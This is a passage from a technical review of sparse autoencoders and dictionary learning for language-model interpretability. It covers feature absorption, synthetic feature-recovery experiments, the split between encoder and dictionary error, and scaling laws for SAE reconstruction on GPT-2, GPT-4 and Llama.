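In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) sets aside optimisation and encoding by studying dictionaries that minimise reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity, with an ideal code for every input. He derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. These conditions imply that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is.

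The earlier "elephant" example of feature absorption shows why. If its two features have orthogonal directions and each has strength 1, separate latents need a total activity of 2, while a single latent along their sum needs only √2, about 1.41. The single latent needs less activity for any two directions that are not perfectly aligned. Dorrell's conditions show that absorption is one way of turning a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Another is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one.

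The objective can be lowered in the same way whenever two latents are active together, if the dictionary has spare latents. Dorrell shows that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, there is an optimal solution with one latent per data point. Adding latents keeps lowering the objective until every activation's unexplained part is shorter than the penalty λ. So a wider dictionary lowers approximation error partly by dividing its categories more finely, and the optimal features don't stabilize into a natural set at any width.

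Dorrell checked the conditions on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs, he found no violations on the kind of web text used in training. He also found none on English Wikipedia. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia, on computer code, and on activations from other layers, where they increased with distance from layer 8. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words is active very widely, including whenever a certain grammatical latent is active. A dictionary can be optimal for one distribution but not for another, and training on text of the new kind would help here.

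Tang and Dorrell's explanations of absorption imply different remedies. Tang and colleagues derive it as a partial minimum with avoidable loss, so better training should reduce it. In Dorrell's account, even the best dictionary has absorption, so better training would leave it in place or make it worse. The GPT-2 check somewhat favours Dorrell's account because the trained SAE met his conditions. It is not decisive, because those conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and he tested them only on pairs and on sets of up to 100 latents. For objectives that reward sparsity, changing the objective looks more promising than better training.

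### The results side by side

| Result | Error concerned | Main assumptions | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary loss gap of order √(dm/n) (Vainsencher and colleagues) | Estimation | Independent activations of length 1, ideal codes | Yes |
| Gap of order √(dm/n) for a predictor on sparse codes (Mehta and Gray) | Estimation | Clearly inactive latents, no near-duplicate directions | Yes |
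| Excess log loss of a probe near d/2n | Estimation | Correct logistic model, n much larger than d | Yes |
| A probe can fit random labels up to about 2d examples (Cover) | Estimation | Points in general position | Yes |
| Linear recovery needs about (k²/log k) · log(N/k) dimensions (Garg and colleagues) | Approximation for probes, inference for SAEs | Must work for every k-sparse input | No |
| Linear recovery with about k log N dimensions (Vompa) | The same | Random directions, fixed set of active features | No, but the limit is milder |
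| Non-zero amortisation gap (O'Neill and colleagues) | Inference | Exact recovery of all K-sparse signals, one-pass encoder | No |
| Partial minima (Tang and colleagues) | Optimisation | Features almost always occur alone | No; resetting dead latents can |
| Zero loss without true features (Tang and colleagues) | Non-identifiability, outside the split | The same, with more latents than features and no sparsity penalty | No; known anchor features can |
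| Optimal dictionaries split or absorb hierarchies (Dorrell) | Recovery of features, outside the split | Penalty on total activity, ideal codes | No |

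## Experiments where the true features are known

The theorems do not show how large each error is in practice. Researchers cannot measure the errors using a dictionary trained on a real language model, because nobody knows the true features to compare it with. Many therefore generate synthetic activations. They draw random feature directions, switch on a few features for each example and add up the corresponding directions. Because they know the true dictionary and codes, they can test whether a tool recovers the features and how well it reconstructs the activations.

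### Swapping one part at a time

Known features also let researchers replace one part of an SAE with a perfect or nearly perfect one and leave the other part alone.

| Dictionary | Codes from | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| True | Iterative solver | Whether the problem is solvable at all |
| True | Learned encoder | Inference error without any dictionary error |
| Learned by the SAE | Iterative solver | Mostly the faults of the dictionary |
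| Learned by the SAE | The SAE's own encoder | Both kinds of error together |

Replacing the SAE's encoder with a solver, while keeping the SAE's dictionary fixed, measures the inference error. Replacing the learned dictionary with the true one, while using a solver in both cases, measures how much the learned dictionary hurts performance. The order of the swaps matters because a better encoder that helps a lot with a good dictionary can make almost no difference with a bad one.

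### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues ran the swaps on a very small problem. Each activation has 8 numbers and contains exactly 3 of 16 features, with strengths from a standard normal distribution. They compared four ways of computing codes:

- the SAE's single layer
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer between the activation and the code
- sparse coding, which fits a code to each input by gradient descent and learns its own dictionary
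- a hybrid that keeps the SAE's dictionary but optimises the code for each input at test time

In the first set-up the true codes are known, and the encoders learn to predict them directly. Only the SAE and the MLP can do this. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units ended with a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) about 0.1 above the SAE's. MLPs need more computation per step, but MLPs of every width overtook the SAE's final score after roughly the same total computation. The encoders don't learn a dictionary in this set-up, so the gap comes from the encoder's form.

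In the second set-up, the true dictionary is known and the encoders learn by reconstruction. The MLP's MCC was nearly 10 per cent higher than the SAE's, and the hybrid did best. It needs no encoder training in this case, but it must repeat the optimisation for every input.

In the third set-up, neither the codes nor the dictionary is known, as with a real model. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 1,024 samples and tested on another 1,024. The SAE, the MLP and the hybrid recovered the codes about equally well, with the MLP slightly ahead. Sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher and used about as much computation as an MLP with 256 hidden units. The MLP and sparse coding both recovered the dictionary directions about 10 per cent better than the SAE.

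The hybrid was the best method when it used the true dictionary, but with a dictionary learned by an SAE it did about as well as the SAE's own encoder. So better inference helped only when the dictionary was good.

When O'Neill and colleagues repeated the known-codes test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the MLP's advantage grew slightly. They also tried a Zipf distribution, in which a few features are common and most are rare. Under this distribution, with neither the codes nor the dictionary known, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

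The exact size of these gaps is uncertain for two reasons. First, half the draws from a standard normal distribution are negative. Sparse coding as O'Neill and colleagues define it can output negative strengths but a ReLU encoder cannot, which may exaggerate sparse coding's lead over the SAE. Second, they found that a standard dictionary-learning algorithm from a software library clearly outperformed their own implementations of all the methods, so some of the shortfall in the third set-up is optimisation error.

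### A check on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three tools on layer 9 activations of GPT-2 small, collected over 406 million tokens of web text. Each tool had 16,896 latents, and the activations had 768 dimensions. The sparse-coding tool was a "locally competitive algorithm" (LCA) with 100 solver steps per batch. They scored 500 random latents from each tool by automated interpretability, with one copy of GPT-4o writing descriptions and another predicting activations from them. The F1 score combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of activating examples that were identified.

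| Tool | Variance left | Active latents (L0) | Dead latents | Median F1 of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | about 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

(The L0 for LCA ignores values below 0.00001, as none of its codes are exactly zero.)

The MLP reconstructed activations better than the SAE while using fewer active latents, so its extra capacity reduced error on real activations. Its latents were also easier to describe, contrary to a common worry that a powerful encoder would find unnatural features. But GPT-4o was given only the examples that activated each latent most strongly, and a latent that is easy to describe may still not be a feature the model uses. The LCA result is weak evidence about sparse coding in general, because O'Neill and colleagues had not optimised LCA for this scale.

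### From 50 to 10,000 features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used much larger synthetic problems and modern SAE designs. In most of their experiments, 10 features are active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Their solver is FISTA, which starts from an empty code and repeats the step

z ← S(z − ηDᵀ(Dz − x))

The term in brackets moves the code z in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, with step size η. S then shrinks every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. FISTA also adds momentum to reduce the number of steps needed. Later steps can switch off a latent that became active early if other latents explain the activation better, which a one-pass encoder cannot do.

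The comparison includes these methods:

- FISTA with the true dictionary
- DL-FISTA, which alternates between FISTA and updates to a dictionary of its own
- SAEs with several activation functions, including ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK
- FISTA on an SAE's frozen dictionary, starting from zero
- the same, starting from the SAE's codes
- a linear probe on the raw activations

The last FISTA variant, which starts from the SAE's codes, added little. With a fixed dictionary and penalty, FISTA solves a convex problem, so every starting point leads to the same lowest loss. After 100 steps the two starts gave the same MCC, and starting from the SAE's codes helped only when the solver ran for 10 steps or fewer.

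Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of features from 50 to 10,000, with 5,000 training samples each time. For every number of features, FISTA with the true dictionary had an MCC of at least 0.95 and an accuracy of about 0.97 on a classification task with feature combinations absent from training. The problem is therefore solvable, and the failures of the other methods must come from their dictionaries or encoders.

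DL-FISTA did well up to about 500 features, where its accuracy on the new combinations was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. At 10,000 features its MCC had dropped to about 0.3 and the linear probe was more accurate. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

A separate experiment varied the number of samples from 100 to 100,000, with 100 features in 47 dimensions. DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to about 0.98 with 1,000, and its accuracy on new combinations reached 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the probe. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45. The JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the number of samples increased.

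Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning doesn't scale well. Their design leaves a simpler explanation open, because the number of samples stayed at 5,000 as the number of features grew. The average number of times each feature appears in training is the number of samples times 10, divided by the number of features:

| Features | Samples | Average appearances per feature | MCC of DL-FISTA |
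|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | about 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | about 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 | about 0.3 |

With 10,000 features, a typical feature appears only five times, so the poor result may be mostly estimation error, which more data would reduce. A run with 10,000 features and a million samples would test this, but the sample-size experiment covers only 100 features.

### Combinations that never occurred in training

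The accuracy figures come from a test of whether feature 1 has a strength above 0.5. Feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. A method that has isolated feature 1 should not be affected by this change.

A case with three features in two dimensions shows why a linear probe can fail on new combinations of features. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, with the first twice as long as the others, and the training data contains features 1 and 2 together or features 2 and 3 together. One straight line correctly classifies all of this data by whether z₁ is above 0.5. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the same line tests whether z₁ is above (1 + z₃)/2, because feature 3 pushes the activation back across the line. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, this misclassifies a quarter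 of the inputs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' general formula gives the same 75 per cent accuracy. More training examples of the old combinations would not move the line, since it already classifies them perfectly.

A stronger encoder did not solve the problem either. In a similar three-feature example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE. It then recovered the features almost perfectly on combinations seen in training, with inference error close to zero. On the new combination it failed completely, assigning every input to one of the training combinations. An encoder's inference error on the training distribution is therefore a poor predictor of its error elsewhere.

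### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues have given two different explanations for the SAEs' failures. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they attribute the failures to amortisation, writing that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that solving for each input helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the current version of the paper, they call dictionary learning the bottleneck and report that a solver on the SAE's dictionary doesn't close the gap. The current version isn't fully consistent, because an appendix still describes steady gains from changing the encoder, especially on new combinations.

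Part of the confusion comes from what they call the amortisation gap. Their sample-size experiment compares DL-FISTA with SAEs, and these differ in both parts. Write M(D, e) for the MCC of a dictionary D with codes from e, D_F for the dictionary that DL-FISTA learns, D_S for the SAE's dictionary and ê for the SAE's encoder. Then

M(D_F, FISTA) − M(D_S, ê) = [M(D_S, FISTA) − M(D_S, ê)] + [M(D_F, FISTA) − M(D_S, FISTA)]

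The first bracket is the gain from better inference on the same dictionary, and the second is the gain from a better dictionary. The sample-size experiment measures only the total on the left, so the finding that "more data does not close the amortisation gap" is about the difference between two whole pipelines. Measuring the first bracket would require running FISTA on the frozen SAE dictionary at every sample size.

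Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran that swap with 5,000 samples. For most SAEs, the encoder and both versions of FISTA on the frozen dictionary had an MCC between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. The first bracket is therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the difference comes from the dictionary.

The solver's penalty was 0.1, a thousand times the one used in SAE training, which might have put the solver at a disadvantage. A sweep over penalties found a somewhat larger gain from inference. With 5,000 features, the best penalty raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with about 0.95 for the true dictionary. Better inference therefore recovers 0.15 of the 0.70 shortfall, and the remaining 0.55 is due to the dictionary, though this split is only rough because MCC is not a loss. The split is consistent with other checks, which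 found that the learned directions have the right lengths but point the wrong way, and that correcting their lengths has no effect.

TopK SAEs with 100 features are an exception. Their dictionary directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on that dictionary has an MCC of about 0.87 even on new combinations. But about half the latents the encoder activates are wrong, and its codes had an MCC of at most 0.45 in the sample-size experiment. These numbers come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the encoder is the larger problem here. At 5,000 features the dictionary is poor too, and only about 3 per cent of the latents the encoder activates are correct.

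The evidence therefore supports the newer answer better for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and the older answer better for TopK SAEs on small problems. Both answers are consistent with the hybrid's results in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments.

An SAE's dictionary can still be a useful starting point. With 100 features, DL-FISTA needed about 50 rounds of updates to reach an MCC of 0.94 from a random dictionary, but only 5 from a TopK SAE's dictionary. Both starts led to the same final score, so the data contained enough information to find the better dictionary, even though the SAE didn't find it.

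### The same methods on Pythia and Gemma

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared whole pipelines on two language models. They trained classifiers on each method's codes for eight text-classification datasets, on topics such as news categories, product reviews and programming languages. Each figure is the test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Latents | Linear probe on raw activations | SAE | DL-FISTA |
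|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 2,048 | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 points. Its average lead over the linear probe was only 0.17 points on both Gemma and Pythia, and on Pythia that is about as large as the variation between seeds. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens.

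These results show that solving for each input's code separately is feasible with 16,384 latents, and that the resulting codes keep slightly more of the relevant information than the SAE's. They do not show whether this advantage comes from the dictionary or from the way the codes are computed, because DL-FISTA differs from the SAE in both, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues report no experiment on real activations that swaps only one of them.

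### When the sparsity setting is wrong

The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs in these experiments were also hardly sparse. They activated about 90 latents per input, although only 10 of the 100 features were active. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the wrong number of active latents is enough to spoil a dictionary, even with plenty of data and features that don't overlap.

Their simplest example has 5 orthogonal features, with 2 active on average. One feature tends to occur with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the feature they tend to occur with. This component was negative when the correlation was negative, and absent when there was no correlation.

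The reason is that a mixed latent can give a lower reconstruction error when few latents may be active. Suppose an SAE may use one latent per input, and there are two orthogonal features of strength 1. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both occur on another 40 per cent, and neither occurs on the rest. If each latent matches one feature, every input with both features has a squared error of 1, so the average over all inputs is 0.4. If the first latent instead points halfway between the two features, it reconstructs the joint inputs perfectly and leaves an error of 0.5 when feature 1 is alone, so the average falls to 0.2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for two features that whenever the features co-occur and only one latent may be active, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the loss.

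A larger example has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity, a standard way to compare SAE designs, would therefore favor the trained SAE even though the other one has the true features.

An L0 of 18 also mixed some latents but left many correct, while an L0 of 5 mixed all of them. Training that began with too many active latents and gradually reduced them to 11 found the right features. Training that began with too few did not fully recover after the setting was corrected, so it had optimisation error in addition to the error from the wrong setting.

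Setting L0 too low changes D°, the dictionary that minimises reconstruction error at the chosen sparsity. Here D° itself mixes the true features, so more data brings the learned dictionary closer to D° but no closer to the true features.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between dictionary directions, because latents that mix features resemble one another. In their toy models, this average is lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rises sharply below an L0 of about 200, and the latents are also most useful for classification near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The evidence is indirect, and on Gemma the minimum is so broad that the measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at picking the best one.

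### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery under conditions closer to those in real models, using 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs were given the correct number of latents and the correct L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but closely matched only 3 features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

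Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. That may be right, but BatchTopK did as well as TopK on the benchmark of Tang and colleagues, so the advantage depends on the data or the training settings. The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues also uses unusually few dimensions for its features. It has 100, but recovering the codes would take about 200 by the rule of thumb that a solver needs about 2k ln(N/k) dimensions.

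In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a dataset of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only if "animal" is. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples and scored each latent as a detector for its closest true feature. The Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that its first few latents can reconstruct the input on their own, did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most common features scored 0.974, so the activations contain the information that the SAEs miss, at least in a form that can be extracted using labels.

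The benchmark also shows that a stronger encoder does not guarantee better feature recovery. A matching-pursuit SAE replaces the encoder with matching pursuit and trains the dictionary together with this greedy solver. It had the best reconstruction of all but among the worst feature recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further and its recovery got worse, because the SAE had learned to use accidental overlaps between features to reduce reconstruction error.

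This is consistent with FISTA's good results on a true dictionary. A better solver lowers the inference error for any given dictionary, but training with it also changes the dictionary, which can move away from the features. The type of solver also matters, because matching pursuit never revises an earlier choice, so one wrong latent affects all later ones. FISTA instead adjusts all the strengths together.

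### How far the results carry over

In all of these datasets, activations are sums of fixed directions by construction. An SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to do better on a language model, which is why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. Success on these datasets is less informative, because real activations may contain features that are not single directions, or structure that nobody has thought to simulate.

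The sizes of the errors carry over to real models even less well than the failures do. They depend on the number of features, how many are active, how much they overlap and how often they occur together, and researchers had to guess all of these. For example, O'Neill and colleagues used independent features with a constant number active, which leaves out the correlations that cause the mixing in *Sparse but Wrong*. SynthSAEBench includes correlations but has four times as many features as latents. This may be realistic, but it means no amount of data would let an SAE of that size represent every feature separately.

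Researchers can also use synthetic data to check the metrics they rely on when the true features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests whether scores on sparse probing and two other SAEBench metrics rise and fall with recovery of the true features on SynthSAEBench. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds chosen combinations of natural-language concepts from training, so whether SAEs on language models also fail on unseen combinations is still untested.

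## Training runs that vary dictionary size and data

Researchers cannot substitute the true dictionary in a real language model, but they can train many SAEs, varying the number of latents and the amount of data, and measure how the reconstruction error changes. This shows how much of the error is removed by a larger dictionary, how much by longer training or more data, and how much seems to remain.

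### How a grid of runs separates the terms

The method comes from language-model training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the loss of a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens (words or word-pieces) as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This form comes from a decomposition much like Bottou and Bousquet's. E is the loss of the best possible predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the approximation error of a model with N parameters. The third combines estimation and optimisation error, because a model that reads each token once runs out of data and training steps together.

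A single training run measures only the sum of the terms. Varying dictionary size alone changes only the second term, and varying the data alone changes only the third. If the power law holds, each doubling of N reduces the second term by the same fraction, so the gains from successive doublings shrink by a constant ratio. Summing that series gives the total reduction still available from increasing dictionary size. The same calculation works for data, and the floor is what remains after both reductions.

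For an SAE, "size" is the number of latents. The loss floor comes from the sparsity limit and the one-pass encoder, not from anything like the unpredictability of text, since a perfect copy of the activation has zero loss. This floor isn't a strict limit. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent, though this would take far more latents than any real run uses. A fitted floor is best read as error that falls too slowly to notice over the sizes tested.

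### Scaling laws for GPT-2 and GPT-4

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on the GPT-4 series, including GPT-4. In one set of experiments, the lowest error they found at a given compute budget fell as a power law in compute. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found a similar law for their training loss on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. As the budget grew, the best number of latents increased somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

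In another set of runs, Gao and colleagues trained each SAE until its error stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary took about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many tokens. They note that this pattern must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would shrink towards zero.

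A plain power law did not fit these results well. Adding a constant improved the fits substantially, which surprised Gao and colleagues, who had seen no clear reason for a floor. One explanation they offer is that activations contain some unstructured noise. For GPT-4 they also fitted a law in n and the number of active latents k:

L(n, k) = e^(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k) · n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + e^(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

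L is the fraction of variance unexplained, and the last term is the floor. There is no data term because the law describes SAEs trained to convergence. With 131,072 latents it gives:

| Active latents k | Dictionary-size term | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Allowing more active latents (a larger k) lowers both terms. It also increases the benefit of a larger dictionary. Doubling the dictionary size cuts the size term by about 11 per cent at k = 32 and about 14 per cent at k = 128.

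The individual GPT-4 fits are noisy because Gao and colleagues tried only a coarse range of learning rates. The series excludes their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens, because training it to convergence would have taken too much compute. The law was also fitted to a single layer, and *The Geometric Wall* (2026) examines how it varies across layers.

Varying the width alone is not enough to identify an error floor. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) also measured error against width at k = 32, on GPT-2, but trained every SAE on about 820 million tokens. If the widest SAEs needed more tokens, the curve would flatten even if the error were not near a floor.

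### Ninety-six runs on Llama

Koriagin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. They used four widths (16k to 128k latents) and three amounts of training data (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations).

For each of these twelve combinations, they also tried eight sizes of buffer, from 1/128 of the budget to all of it. The buffer is the stored set of activations that a run passes over until it has used up its budget. At the largest budget, the runs ranged from 128 passes over 10 million activations to one pass over 1.28 billion. All runs for the same combination take the same number of optimisation steps, so the differences in their results come from the number of unique activations.

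Explained variance (EV) on held-out text rose quickly with buffer size and then levelled off. The table gives the best EV for each combination and the smallest tested buffer that came within 0.005 of it.

| Latents | Best EV, 128M budget | Best EV, 640M | Best EV, 1.28B | Buffer needed, 128M budget | Buffer needed, 640M | Buffer needed, 1.28B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 8M | 20M | 20M |
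| 32k | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 | 16M | 40M | 40M |
| 64k | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 16M | 80M | 80M |
| 128k | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 16M | 80M | 160M |

At the largest budget, the required buffer grows in proportion to the dictionary, at about 1,250 unique activations per latent. Each activation switches on 32 latents, so the average latent is active about 40,000 times in such a buffer. This linear growth matches the form of Vainsencher and colleagues' bound, though the bound requires far more data. Gao and colleagues found slower growth in a different quantity, the total number of tokens until training converges.

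Smaller buffers mainly save storage. One Llama activation takes 8 KiB, so 1.28 billion of them fill 9.5 TiB, while the 20 million that a 16k dictionary needs fill 153 GiB. Across the grid, the smaller buffers cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. At the middle budget, the factor is 8 to 32 if the tolerated loss is 0.005 and 4 to 16 if it is 0.0025. The SAE still trains for the same number of steps, so the saving in computation is smaller.

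### The three-term budget

Koriagin and colleagues fitted this law to all 96 runs:

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 · D^(−0.486) − 0.440 · N^(−0.477)

D is the number of latents and N the effective number of activations, which equals the training budget when no activation repeats. The coefficients make sense only if D is in thousands and N in millions. For 32k latents and 1.28 billion fresh activations, those units give an EV of 0.685, close to the measured 0.681, while raw counts would give 0.758.

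The unexplained variance of that SAE then divides as follows:

| Part | Share of variance | Change if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.240 | – |
| Dictionary size | 0.061 | −0.017 for twice the latents |
| Effective data | 0.015 | −0.004 for twice the data |

About three quarters of the error is floor. Of the rest, dictionary size accounts for four times as much as data.

The measured EVs support the same ranking without a fitted curve. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to latents times activations, so 64k latents with 640 million activations need about as much as 32k latents with 1.28 billion. The wider SAE reached an EV of 0.700 and the narrower one 0.681. At the next compute level, 128k latents with the middle number of activations reached 0.711, compared with 0.703 for 64k latents with the largest number.

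That comparison measures only reconstruction. Gao and colleagues caution that it favours wide dictionaries, which have more latents to choose from for each activation. Dorrell showed that a wider dictionary can also lower its error by dividing its categories more finely.

### What a repeated activation is worth

When a run passes over its buffer several times, the law needs a value for the repeats. Koriagin and colleagues took their formula from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), who developed it for language models in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. It assumes that the value of each further pass decays exponentially. With U unique activations and R repeats after the first pass,

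N = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* sets how quickly repeated data loses its value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at about 15 for language models and found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text. For SAEs, Koriagin and colleagues got a better fit by letting R* fall with width, as 103.3 · D^(−0.526), where D is the number of latents in thousands. This gives about 24 for 16k latents, 17 for 32k, 12 for 64k and 8 for 128k, so repetition helps wide dictionaries less.

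Take 32k latents, a budget of 1.28 billion and a buffer of 40 million:

- The run makes 32 passes, so R = 31, and R* is 16.7.
- e^(−31/16.7) is 0.156, so the bracket equals 1 + 16.7 × 0.844, or about 15.1.
- The effective number of activations is 40 million × 15.1, or about 603 million.
- The data term rises from 0.015 with fresh activations to 0.021.

The law predicts that storing 1/32 of the activations loses 0.006 of the variance. The measured loss was at most 0.005, so the law slightly overestimates the loss here and implies a buffer of 80 million. Across the twelve combinations, the buffer size implied by the law matched the measurements in six and was one step too large in the other six. Repeating the 40 million stored activations endlessly could not raise the effective number above about 708 million.

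The replay runs also show that the "data" term is mostly optimisation error. With 128k latents, one pass over 128 million activations gave an EV of 0.673, while eight passes over 160 million gave about 0.715 or more. The number of unique activations is similar, so nearly all of the improvement must come from taking ten times as many optimisation steps. A researcher can therefore reduce this error by training longer on activations already in storage.

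Estimation error dominates only when the buffer is very small. With 32k latents and a budget of 128 million, training on a buffer of 1 million activations gave an EV of 0.587, compared with 0.661 for training on fresh activations for the same number of steps.

### Other layers, models and texts

Koriagin and colleagues repeated the buffer experiment with 32k latents in several other settings. EV levelled off in all of them, but at different values. The best EV was 0.713 at layer 5 of Llama and 0.697 at layer 25. With TopK SAEs on three Qwen3 models, the best EV ranged from 0.743 for the 8B model to 0.796 for the 1.7B model.

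At the middle budget, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all needed 40 million unique activations. SAEs trained on activations from Python code also needed 40 million, and those trained on activations from mathematical text needed 80 million. The code and mathematics comparisons each use the fresh run on the same kind of text as their reference. They test only whether the curve flattens, not whether the same coefficients apply to these kinds of text.

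The law also predicted runs left out of the fit fairly well. When fitted to the smallest and largest budgets, it predicted EV at the middle budget with a typical error of 0.003. A fit to the three narrower dictionaries predicted the 128k dictionary well at the largest budget but less well at smaller budgets, where that dictionary had not finished training. The curve had the same shape for other layers and models, though Koriagin and colleagues refitted its level. They tested only one dictionary width in those cases, so the effect of width in other models remains unknown.

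### Where the law is weak

The law adds separate terms for width and data, so it implies that more data helps every dictionary equally. The measurements disagree. The table compares the EV gained by going from 128 million to 1.28 billion activations:

| Latents | Measured gain | Gain according to the law |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 32k | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 64k | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| 128k | 0.047 | 0.029 |

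Wide dictionaries benefit more from more data, as the theory of estimation error would suggest. Going from 640 million to 1.28 billion activations raised the 128k dictionary's best EV by 0.009, but raised the 32k dictionary's by less than 0.001. The law averages over this difference, so its data term of 0.015 is probably too high for 32k latents.

Differences this small are also hard to trust. The law's typical error on the runs it was fitted to is 0.005, more than the 0.004 change it predicts from doubling the data. Koriagin and colleagues trained each configuration once, so the variation in EV between random seeds is unknown.

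They also used the same peak learning rate for every width. Gao and colleagues found that the largest workable learning rate falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so it is 2.8 times smaller at 128k latents than at 16k. If one rate suited some widths better than others, the difference would be mistaken for an effect of dictionary size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, a study of language-model scaling, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 hyperparameter settings for each small model, and needed 256 for an accurate one.

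The floor is the largest term and the least certain, because it is extrapolated beyond the measurements. The best EV on the grid is 0.720, and the fitted ceiling is 0.760. A cruder calculation uses only the four best EVs at the largest budget. Successive doublings of the dictionary raised EV by 0.028, 0.022 and 0.017, each gain about 0.77 times the one before. If that ratio held indefinitely, further doublings would add another 0.056, for a ceiling of about 0.776 at that budget. The fitted law gives 0.746 for unlimited width at the same budget. Two reasonable estimates from the same runs therefore differ by 0.03, twice the whole data term.

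Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in language models. They fitted the law of Hoffmann and colleagues to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. For a given target loss, the compute estimates from the extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Optimising the fit better narrowed this range but did not always eliminate it. Lourie and colleagues also warn that extrapolating the loss from small models compounds small errors.

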